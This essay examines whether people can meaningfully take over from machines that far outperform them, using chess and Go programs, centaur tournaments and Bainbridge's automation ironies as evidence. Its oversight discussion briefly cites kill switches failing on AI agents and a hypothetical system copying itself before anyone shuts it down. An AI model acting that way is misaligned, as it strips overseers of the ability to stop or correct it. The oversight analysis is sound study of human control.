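# Whether human takeover stays meaningful once machines far outperform people

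## What can "taking over" from a machine mean?

Human takeover means that a person continues a task a machine was doing, usually because the machine has failed or someone has switched it off. Designers of aircraft, power plants, cars and decision software often designate a person as the fallback, who does the work or makes the situation safe once the main system is gone. For example, players in the freestyle chess tournaments of the 2000s, online events that allowed any outside help, relied on engines (programs that choose chess moves). Sometimes an engine crashed in the middle of a game, and the player had to continue without it, with the clock running, from a position the engine had helped to build.

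When a machine failed, people mostly got it working again. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in the June 2006 event, reported that newer server software restarted an interrupted game automatically, while older versions required the tournament director to restart it by hand. Three engines playing without human help reached the tie-breaks, where people entered their moves manually because of the earlier crashes, but the engines still chose the moves. A year earlier, Konstantin Orfenov's computer power supply failed two days before the main event. He borrowed another computer from work, as he told ChessBase in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

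The person in such a team, which players call a centaur, has real skills. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, lists managing time, deepening the analysis of critical lines, comparing programs, choosing between moves the engines rate as equal, and applying structural knowledge of chess. Most of these are skills in directing engines and are of little use without one.

### Four acts under one name

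A player overseeing a chess engine can do four different things that people call human control. The player can override the engine by rejecting one of its moves and playing another while it keeps running. The player can stop, either by switching the engine off or by ending the game with a resignation or an agreed draw. The player can replace the engine, choosing every move from then on at the engine's standard. Finally, the player can fall back on a degraded mode, a planned way of working that delivers less but that people can sustain without the main system. In chess, that might mean exchanging pieces to reach a simple ending.

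The literature on AI does not use this division. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related terms, ranging from an AI that does "the right thing" to people's ability to regain control of a situation. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes a more useful distinction from the philosophers Baum and Laux. They distinguish a person *in* the loop, without whose contribution the process yields no output, from a person *on* the loop, who stands outside the process and can prevent, modify or override its output. A person can override or stop a machine from outside the process, but takeover moves them inside it at the moment of failure.

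*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for oversight to reduce harm, from least to most demanding: handover, where people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence; error detection; and synergy, where person and machine together can outperform either alone. This ranking makes sense when the person could do the job without the machine. If the machine is far better, taking over without a drop in performance is no longer the easiest of the three and may be the hardest, since a person may be able to spot one bad output without being able to produce all the good ones.

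European law names only some of these acts. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse an output, to halt the system "in a safe state", and to decide not to use it. It does not require that anyone be able to do the system's work. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring a person who is able to override, not merely one who is present. The duties for uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, according to the same analysis, contracts between companies determine whether a human fallback is real, if anything does.

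### What each act demands

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do the job properly. Self-control and motivation matter just as much when the machine is mediocre. The power and knowledge needed depend on what the overseer has to do, and some of these requirements grow with the skill gap, the difference in performance between the machine and the best person available to replace it.

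| Act | Knowledge of the state | Time | Skill | Working tools | What grows with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override one decision | The case at hand and the machine's choice | Before the decision takes effect | Enough to be right where the machine is wrong | A view of the decision and a way to change it | Knowledge and skill |
| Stop the machine | That something is wrong and that halting is safe | Before the harm | Little | A switch that works and a safe state to halt in | Knowing when to stop |
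| Replace it at full performance | The whole current picture | The machine's own pace | The machine's own level | All the inputs and controls, minus the machine | Nearly everything |
| Run a degraded mode | The reduced task | Human pace | Ordinary skill, kept in practice | Tools independent of the main system | The amount of service lost |

Overriding a machine means changing one of its decisions while it keeps running, so the person has to pick the right decision to change. Suppose a person and a machine answer the same yes-or-no questions, the person is right 80% of the time, and the two err independently. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the person is right in about 31% of the cases where they disagree (0.08 out of 0.26). If the machine is right 99% of the time, that figure falls to about 4% (0.008 out of 0.206). Disagreement alone is then a poor reason to intervene, and the person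 needs something more, such as a fact the machine lacks or an independent sign that it has malfunctioned.

Stopping a machine seems to be the least demanding way to take over, since anyone can press a button without having a view on what the machine should have done instead. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) points out that ceasing to act can be extremely unsafe if the system was controlling a car or an aircraft. It suggests that a shutdown counts as safe if it leaves a situation that a person can safely take over. On that definition, a safe shutdown includes a handoff to a person. The skill gap therefore still matters, because whether a situation is safe depends on the abilities of whoever has to proceed from it.

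In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about the operators of industrial plants, recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. She considered manual shutdown usable if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

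AI agents, which carry out chains of actions on their own, are even harder to stop. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not work on them, and that people may be unable to override an action once it is consequential and irreversible. Critch and Krueger imagine a system that builds and runs copies of itself before anyone shuts it down.

A degraded mode avoids much of this by giving people a reduced task. In August 2023, for example, staff of Britain's air traffic service entered flight plans by hand at a fraction of the usual rate. People need to be good only at the reduced task, so a better machine does not make the fallback harder to run, but it does make the drop in service larger, because more cases have to wait or go without when the machine fails. The tools people need for the reduced task must also keep working during the failure. Bainbridge worried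 about operators who were highly practised with computer-generated displays and then lost them in an emergency, and she endorsed directly wired displays for the main process information.

### Bainbridge's irony

Her paper deals most fully with replacement at full performance. Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates everything the designer can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

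Taking over a process requires skills that monitoring does not maintain. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target and then has trouble telling whether the oscillation comes from a fault or from clumsy corrections. After monitoring for a long time, a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people best recall what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

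The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once has no time for this. And since a call for takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, the operator arguably needs more skill than average, but disuse has left them with less.

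This is partly a case for more training, but Bainbridge also makes a harsher claim, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The owners installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If rules can fully specify the decisions, a computer can make them faster than an operator, weighing more dimensions and applying more exact criteria, so no operator can check them in real time. The operator can judge only at a more general level whether the results look acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why the operator's verdict should prevail.

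The conclusion is a little too broad, because checking a result can be far easier than producing it. For example, a passenger who cannot fly can still tell that the aircraft is upside down. Her argument holds for errors that only a better player or controller would recognise.

### Lost skill and a gap that no practice closes

Two different shortfalls are mixed together here, and it helps to write them out. Let *M* be the machine's performance, *P* the best that a person can reach with full practice, and *D* the performance of the person actually on duty. When that person is the best available, the skill gap is

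*M* − *D* = (*M* − *P*) + (*P* − *D*).

Practice can close only the *P* − *D* part of the gap, the skill that a person has lost or never acquired, and doing so takes a lot of money and effort. Most of Bainbridge's remedies address this part. She suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that is impossible, with high-fidelity simulators for fast reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she would train general strategies as well as specific responses. She also notes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

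*M* − *P* comes from the machine's greater speed, memory capacity and depth of calculation, and drill does little to raise these in people beyond a human ceiling. Nickel describes a game that shows how deep the calculation can go. Black had a winning move that led to a rook sacrifice which paid off only about ten moves later. The engine Stockfish took three minutes to find the move on a four-core computer, and Houdini, another strong engine, took 80 minutes to begin favouring it. The centaur playing Black spent three and a half minutes, trusted his engines and missed the win. A strong player can follow such a line afterwards, but searching for one unaided in every position where it might exist is much harder. Chess players can measure *M* − *P* with Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength that predict the score between two opponents.

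One of Bainbridge's proposals changes *M* instead. If a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, she writes, the computer should make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way. This makes the machine easier to check but gives up some of the performance its owners bought it for.

However good the machine was, a well-practised person can cope with an emergency if the performance it requires is below their own. Stopping the process or running it in a degraded mode helps because it lowers the performance required. A machine can also raise that requirement by running a process so close to its limits that only something equally skilled could keep it there.

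### Two time scales

A machine can act too fast for a person to control it, even if that person understands it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, allowed that people may in principle be able to understand, eventually, any machine they can build. But that understanding, and any criticism of the machine, might come long after it had finished its task. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He expected the same difficulty whenever "two control operators on very different time scales act together", whichever is faster. Critch and Krueger quote the passage, without the word "control", in their discussion of shutdown and handoff.

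Wiener also thought that a working off switch was not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because they get no feedback about their body's position. Similarly, when a machine takes in data faster than its makers can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Stopping the factory didn't require fast reflexes, but the information reached the owner too slowly.

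People cannot count on the machine to alert them when they need to take over. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the belief that automated systems will pass control to people in unusual situations as a flawed assumption. A system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody built in a mechanism for handing over control.

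The difference in pace affects some of the four acts more than others. A person who overrides the machine has to act before each decision takes effect, and a person who replaces it has to keep up with its work indefinitely. A person who stops the machine only has to do so before the harm occurs, and a degraded mode can slow the work to a human pace. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult engines, which removes most of the time pressure but leaves the differences between people and engines in memory and depth of calculation.

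Wiener expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising. Anyone who names a person as the fallback relies on some version of that expectation, and how strong a version they need depends on what the person is supposed to do. Which of the four acts keeps its value as the gap between machines and people widens?

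## How far ahead are chess and Go programs, and can practice close the gap?

In chess, Elo ratings put a number on the skill gap. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a player whose rating is *d* points below the opponent's,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Two players with equal Elo ratings can each expect to score 50%. Every 400 rating points between them multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a player rated 400 points lower can expect to score one point for every ten the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points lower can expect one for every hundred.

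TechSpot, a technology news site, reports an Elo rating of about 3653 for the chess engine Stockfish. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player in history, peaked at 2882. Under the Elo formula, that 771-point deficit gives Carlsen at his peak an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(771/400)), or about 1.2% of the points. Over 100 games, that is roughly two draws and 98 losses. To score 10%, a person would need a rating of about 3270, almost 390 points above Carlsen's best.

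The 1.2% is a rough figure. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every rating in a group of players would not change its predictions for games within that group. Engines and people are mostly rated in separate groups, each from games against their own kind. Subtracting a person's rating from an engine's is reliable only if enough games have been played between people and engines, and few have been recently. The Swedish Chess Computer Association calibrated its engine list against human opponents in 2000, when the best programs had only recently caught up with the best people.

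Current lists show how much an engine's rating depends on the pool in which it is measured. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, a rating list for engines, gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612 on a single processor. It was rated 3829 and 4093 on two lists that Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, posted for chess variants that shuffle the starting positions. On the second of these, the engine Reckless was rated slightly higher. Banks strongly advises readers to consult other lists as well. Subtracting Carlsen's rating of 2882 from Stockfish 18's three ratings, which carelessly ignores the differences between pools, would give him an expected score ranging from 1.5% down to 0.1%. All of these figures are close to zero, so the difference hardly matters for anyone who might have to replace the engine.

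Thinking time is another measure of the gap. In 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds against two hours. According to the Stockfish project, version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality.

The engines also keep improving. Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 over version 18. These gains add up to as much as 136 points, but the developers measured each one against the previous version, so they may not carry over in full to other opponents.

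### What Go players learned

Ratings are a poor measure of whether people as a whole are improving, because if everyone improves at the same rate, nobody's rating changes. Researchers instead compare people's moves with an engine's. Go is a good test case because superhuman play arrived suddenly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs became publicly available the following year.

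Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, the superhuman program KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points, so a player's move scores 97 if it gives a chance of winning three points lower than KataGo's move does.

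The quality of professional Go play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. Adjusting for player and move number, Shin and colleagues found that an ordinary move improved by 0.60 percentage points of winning chance. The first move to take a game into a sequence nobody had played before improved by a further 0.52 points. These new moves used to lower a player's winning chance by about 0.61 points more than other moves did, and afterwards by only about 0.09 points more. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, 0.60 points per move comes to about 18 points of winning chance.

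Players certainly copied some of the program's moves, but copying doesn't explain all of their improvement. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo's successor. But when Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose, even though 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

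A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and using KataGo to judge play is a problem because players who train with such programs may come to prefer the same moves. A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) helps with the first problem. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Bilalić and colleagues also summarise a separate study by Choi and co-authors, in which the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

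The levelling-off suggests that players learned the easiest lessons quickly. Their openings also changed less than the excitement at the time implied. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that the burst of change in 2018 was brief and modest in the context of the game's long history.

Chess shows no such jump. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players by 2021, when the data end. One likely reason is that chess professionals had already trained with very strong engines for years, so they had less to learn from the newer ones. Computers do seem to have made learning faster. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and that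 record lasted until 1991. The record is now 12 years and 4 months, and Bilalić and colleagues attribute the drop to strong engines, cheap computers and the internet together.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Most players learn from an engine by using it to analyze particular positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, has been used more ambitiously. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that people did not yet have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

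The researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had also considered. For each comparison, they searched for a pattern of internal activity that separated the two, and treated it as a candidate concept. A concept also had to be teachable, so they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating the concept and checked whether it then found the right move in new ones. Before this training, the earlier version had to agree with the final one less than 20% of the time, a requirement that eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Finally, the researchers kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's own games accounted for better than human games did.

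One of the surviving concepts appears in a puzzle given to a grandmaster. AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. But with Black's pawn on h6, White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later and stand better because the Black king is exposed, while the same sacrifice loses if the pawn isn't there.

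The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
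| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the study is too limited to show more than that. The sample was small, there was no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The first two phases may also have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, though the researchers think players at this level are less susceptible to that than weaker players.

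Even so, the study is good evidence that part of the machine's advantage is ideas that people can learn. It cannot show how large that part is, because the researchers deliberately chose teachable concepts. After the lesson, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles, even with far more time to think than a tournament game allows. They could see some of AlphaZero's ideas but did not trust them enough to play them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

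### Better players, same gap

These results complicate the division of the skill gap into *M* − *P*, which practice cannot close, and *P* − *D*, which it can. Go professionals before 2016 seemed to be near *P*, the human ceiling, because they trained full-time and yet the measured quality of their play had barely improved in decades. Learning from stronger Go programs then took them past that level within two years, so the apparent ceiling was partly a limit of what people knew about the game. A long plateau among dedicated experts is therefore weak evidence that people cannot improve further.

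But the gap also depends on the machine. If a new training method added 100 points to Carlsen's peak rating, an enormous gain at that level, his expected score against an engine that stayed at 3653 would rise from 1.2% to 2.1%. If the engine gained 136 points in the meantime, his expected score would fall to just under 1%, even though he would be playing better chess than any human in history.

People also have little reason to train to play against engines. Tournament rules ban engines during play, so professionals use them to prepare for human opponents. TechSpot describes a new generation of grandmasters who choose moves that engines rate as slightly inferior, because human opponents find them unfamiliar. Those moves would be a mistake against Stockfish, but they can work against a person. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, for example, Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa won a game after playing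 a move that engines had long rated as flawed.

The gains may also mostly narrow differences among people. In professional shogi (Japanese chess), *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* finds that AI reduced the performance gap between players of the same age. That is useful if the person on duty is well below the best human standard, since it shrinks *P* − *D*, but it is not evidence that such a person adds anything to the machine. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 chess studies in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* and warned against treating better human performance as proof that a person and a machine do better together.

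### What training cannot supply

Schut and colleagues suggest three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. Their experiment addresses the last two but not computing power.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could calculate 200 million moves per second, according to Bilalić and colleagues. A person considering one move per second without sleeping would need more than six years to match one second of its calculation. Experts need far less calculation because they recognise patterns and examine only a few promising moves. Training makes them much better at choosing these moves but not much faster at checking them.

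An experiment with the Go program KataGo separates calculation from knowledge. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) had KataGo play against itself, with one side searching 1,000 steps per move and the other only two. The side that searched more won by an average of 58 points. Both sides had the same learned judgement of the board, so the margin came from calculation. A person who absorbed everything KataGo had learned would still be at a severe disadvantage without its search.

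Memory is another likely limit. Cerioli and colleagues studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, placed extra stones at random, and recorded which areas' estimates changed together. When areas depend strongly on one another, a single move can affect several fights at once, and a player has to keep all of them in mind.

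Professionals used to settle such fights earlier. Interdependence in their games began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its old level and close to a strong engine's. Greater skill alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because among amateurs interdependence falls as players get stronger. Professionals seem to have learned from the programs to leave more of the board unresolved.

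People do not handle the resulting positions as well as the programs do. In games that were still balanced, people's error rates rose steadily through the late middlegame, while the engines' appeared to stay low throughout. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that limited working memory explains the remaining difference in style, though they did not test this directly. This pattern weakens the case for human takeover, because the gains that Shin and colleagues measured come from the first 60 moves, whereas a machine can fail at any point, including the late middlegame, where people struggle most.

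Programs also pass on what they have learned more easily than people do. Stockfish 19's training used hundreds of billions of positions, and its developers offer it as a drop-in replacement for the previous version, so every user can have the improvement on the day of release. A person who studied 100 positions a day for 50 years would cover fewer than two million, and the next player would have to start again.

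Even what players learn from an engine can be shallow. Masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked by computer. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls relying on these lines uncritically "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top choice. According to TechSpot, such a player looks strong until the opponent leaves the memorized line, and may then lose without understanding why.

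## Why did human players stop improving on their chess engines?

A person who cannot match an engine might still improve on it by choosing well among its suggestions. Garry Kasparov tried this idea in public in June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, played a six-game match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer during play. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier. Kasparov's explanation was that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

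The eight PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 opened this kind of chess to anyone. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first ahead of teams that included grandmasters, while Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, missed the quarter-finals. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded from this that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone, and even better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

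Some evidence supports the claim. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur consistently took first place in these events, although the best programs were already stronger than any person. It also summarises a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that found no correspondence between players' results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs. But Cramton and Stephen ran three computers at once, so part of their advantage may have come from extra computing power.

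### How good were the freestyle teams?

Tournament victories are a rough test of Kasparov's claim, since each event has only one winner and luck plays a part. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, examined the moves instead in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, to analyse games from all eight PAL/CSS events and games played between unaided engines in the same years. His measures included how often a player's move matched Stockfish's first choice and the player's average error, meaning how much worse the player's moves were than the best available ones by Stockfish's evaluation.

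Freestyle teams accounted for 850 of about 1,700 performances. If they had been no better than the engines, they would have filled about 50 of the top 100 places. They filled 85 when performances were ranked by agreement with Stockfish, but slightly fewer than 50 when ranked by average error.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 60% of its moves and loses 0.10 pawns on each of the others, while an unaided engine matches on 55% and loses 0.08 pawns on each of the others. The team agrees with Stockfish more often but loses more on average, 0.040 pawns per move against the engine's 0.036. Agreement is also a strange measure of a centaur's value, because the person's role is to overrule the engine when it is wrong. A team that consulted several programs and always played the most popular move would probably match Stockfish often.

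The comparison was somewhat unfair to the teams. The lowest errors came mainly from matches run by CEGT, the engine rating list, where programs had two hours for their first 40 moves. Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 or 30 seconds per move. Regan also pooled all the teams, while Kasparov's claim concerned weak players with good methods. Still, the figures suggest a modest benefit from human help. Even in 2005–2008, when centaurs were winning the tournaments, their moves were only about as accurate as those of the best unaided engines.

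### What the person contributed

Correspondence players have described the person's part in the most detail, and much of it is choosing openings. The engine can analyse any position, so the person steers the game towards positions that a particular opponent handles badly. In a comment on Fischer's *A 30 month tournament* (2016), an article about the 28th world correspondence championship, a player using the name Karbuncle reported climbing from a rating of 1800 to above 2500 with an eight-year-old computer, mostly by searching opponents' past games for weaknesses in their openings. If that account is right, a person's work could make up for slow hardware at the time.

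Players also choose between moves when engines disagree, or when one engine rates several moves as equal. According to another commenter on the same article, strong players play each candidate forward by about 15 moves, run the analysis again from the new position, and look for endings they know to be winning.

This helps because an engine searches only to a limited depth and spends little time on lines that look bad early. Positions beyond that depth cannot affect its evaluation. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, gives an example from his 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023).

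On his 12th move, Edwards placed a bishop on d3, which seemed to lose a knight. Black could bring out the queen, draw the knight to the edge of the board, exchange another pair of knights and then trap the first knight by pushing a pawn. Engines rejected the bishop move for this reason, and Edwards says they still rejected it after days of analysis.

But in the position where the knight is trapped, the bishop on d3 attacks a pawn beside the black king. White can give up the bishop for that pawn, check the king with the queen, castle, and bring a rook across the board to join a winning attack. When Edwards started the engine from the position after the sacrifice, it rated White as winning, though only after a very deep search. Edwards had reason to look there because he had written a book about this type of sacrifice. Lobanov saw the danger by move 14 and gave up a knight for two pawns to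 avoid it, but he resigned on move 56.

In this game, Edwards supplied an idea and the engine checked it. This was an override, and he had more than disagreement to justify it. The game is less clear evidence of what people add, because Edwards partly attributes the win to Russian players' lack of access to powerful computers.

Edwards (2023) describes a similar win in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. A published opening guide and the engines of the time both favoured castling, which led to an ending with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that this ending was a draw, because Black could block the pawns on dark squares and White's bishop could move only on light ones. He moved a rook instead of castling and won a different ending.

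### A simulated centaur

These examples don't show how often a weaker partner has something useful to add, or whether anyone can tell when it does. Shoresh and Loewenstein studied this with a team made entirely of programs. One member was Maia, a neural network trained on human games to play as people do. The version they used was rated 1900, which is strong amateur level. The other member was a network from Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Neither network looked ahead. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a third program, the manager, chose between their moves when they disagreed.

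Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish. Maia and Leela were about equally strong in the first experiment. Its scores, shown below, count a draw as half a win.

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by Stockfish, shallow search | 48% |
| Team managed by Stockfish, best result at any depth | 50% |
| Team managed by a network trained on game results | 54% |
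| Team managed by an oracle | 80% |

Stockfish added surprisingly little as a manager. At its greatest search depth, it would have scored 94% by choosing its own moves, but the team it managed scored only about 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a "curse of knowledge". Stockfish rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it could choose a move that needed a strong follow-up from Maia and Leela. The trained network did better without seeing the two suggested moves. It had learned from results which partner tended to do better in which positions.

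The researchers then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, raising the opponent's strength to match and leaving Maia unchanged. With the first version, both kinds of manager still got a better score from the team than Leela achieved alone, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still improved on Leela considerably, though it rarely chose Maia's move. So a few of Maia's moves still mattered a great deal, but the realistic managers could not identify them.

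The oracle's score probably overstates how much Maia's moves contributed. At each disagreement, the oracle played out both moves to the end of the game against the actual opponent, then went back and chose the one with the better result. Such hindsight helps whenever there are two options, even if the second comes from a poor source. Running the oracle with random legal moves in place of Maia's would show how much of the gain came from human-like judgement.

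There are also good reasons why real centaurs might do better than these teams. Maia could not discuss a plan with Leela or ask it to search a line more deeply, as Edwards did to find his bishop move. But Shoresh and Loewenstein also checked whether familiar features of a position, such as the number of pawn groups or the safety of the king, predicted when the equal team's trained manager would prefer Maia. They found only small effects. This is discouraging for real centaurs, because a person deciding when to trust their own judgement over an engine's would want a rule based on such features.

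### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Correspondence chess is the best place to look for a human contribution today, because the players have time, engines and a strong motive to use both well. The players' results have become steadily harder to tell apart. The table uses figures from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) for the 25th to 32nd world championship finals, and reports to the international federation (ICCF) for the last two finals.

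| Final | Games finished | Games with a winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 120 | 30 | 25.0% |
| 26th | 136 | 24 | 17.6% |
| 27th | 136 | 16 | 11.8% |
| 28th | 136 | 20 | 14.7% |
| 29th | 136 | 13 | 9.6% |
| 30th | 136 | 9 | 6.6% |
| 31st | 136 | 15 | 11.0% |
| 32nd | 136 | 17 | 12.5% |
| 33rd | 136 | 10 | 7.4% |
| 34th, by August 2026 | about 57 | 0 | 0% |

When a few games of the 28th final were still in progress, Fischer put the share of decisive games at about 13%. Leonardo Ljubičić, a Croatian engineer who analysed for two or three hours a day and twice that at weekends, won four games and the title. A reader pointed out that all four wins were against the bottom four finishers, and that 94% of the games among the top 14 were drawn. Ljubičić replied that with so many draws, a single loss is enough to put someone near the bottom. Both points are fair, and we can't tell from the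 results alone whether his four opponents were weak or finished low because they lost to him.

One player accounts for most of the apparent recovery in the 32nd final. The cross table that Edwards printed shows Steffen Bock of Germany losing 13 of 16 games. Only four of the 120 games among the other 16 players had a winner. Edwards and three others each finished with two wins and no losses, and Edwards took the title on a tiebreak of 68.25 points to 68. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he says that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. If that game had been a draw, he would have finished half a point behind the other three.

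The 33rd final began in November 2022. A year later, the first 55 games to finish had all been draws, and a contributor to the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) guessed that the only win might come from someone miscopying an engine's move. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died on 7 December 2023. He had by then drawn six of his 16 games, according to Marignon's *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

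When Dronov died, his ten remaining opponents received wins, and those ten shared the world title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists the other 126 games as draws. Three wins and 13 draws had earlier been enough for Dronov to take clear first place in the 29th championship, according to ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*.

The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players, because the ICCF could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws", according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* for 2026. Players usually finish the dullest games first, so one of the remaining games may still end in a win.

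### Two explanations for the draws

The simplest explanation is that people no longer add anything. Every finalist has access to similar engines, and if each plays what the engine suggests, the games are between near-identical programs. A reader of Fischer made this complaint in 2016, asking to be convinced that the engine didn't do 90% of the work. The simulated centaurs also fit this explanation, since the benefit of a weaker partner disappeared as the gap in strength grew.

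The other explanation is that chess is a draw when both sides play well enough, as most strong players have long believed. Better play does seem to mean fewer wins. The Spectator reports that 75% of games had a winner in an old 20-game match, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches. Once an engine can avoid losing on its own, a person will still only draw, no matter how much they improve its moves.

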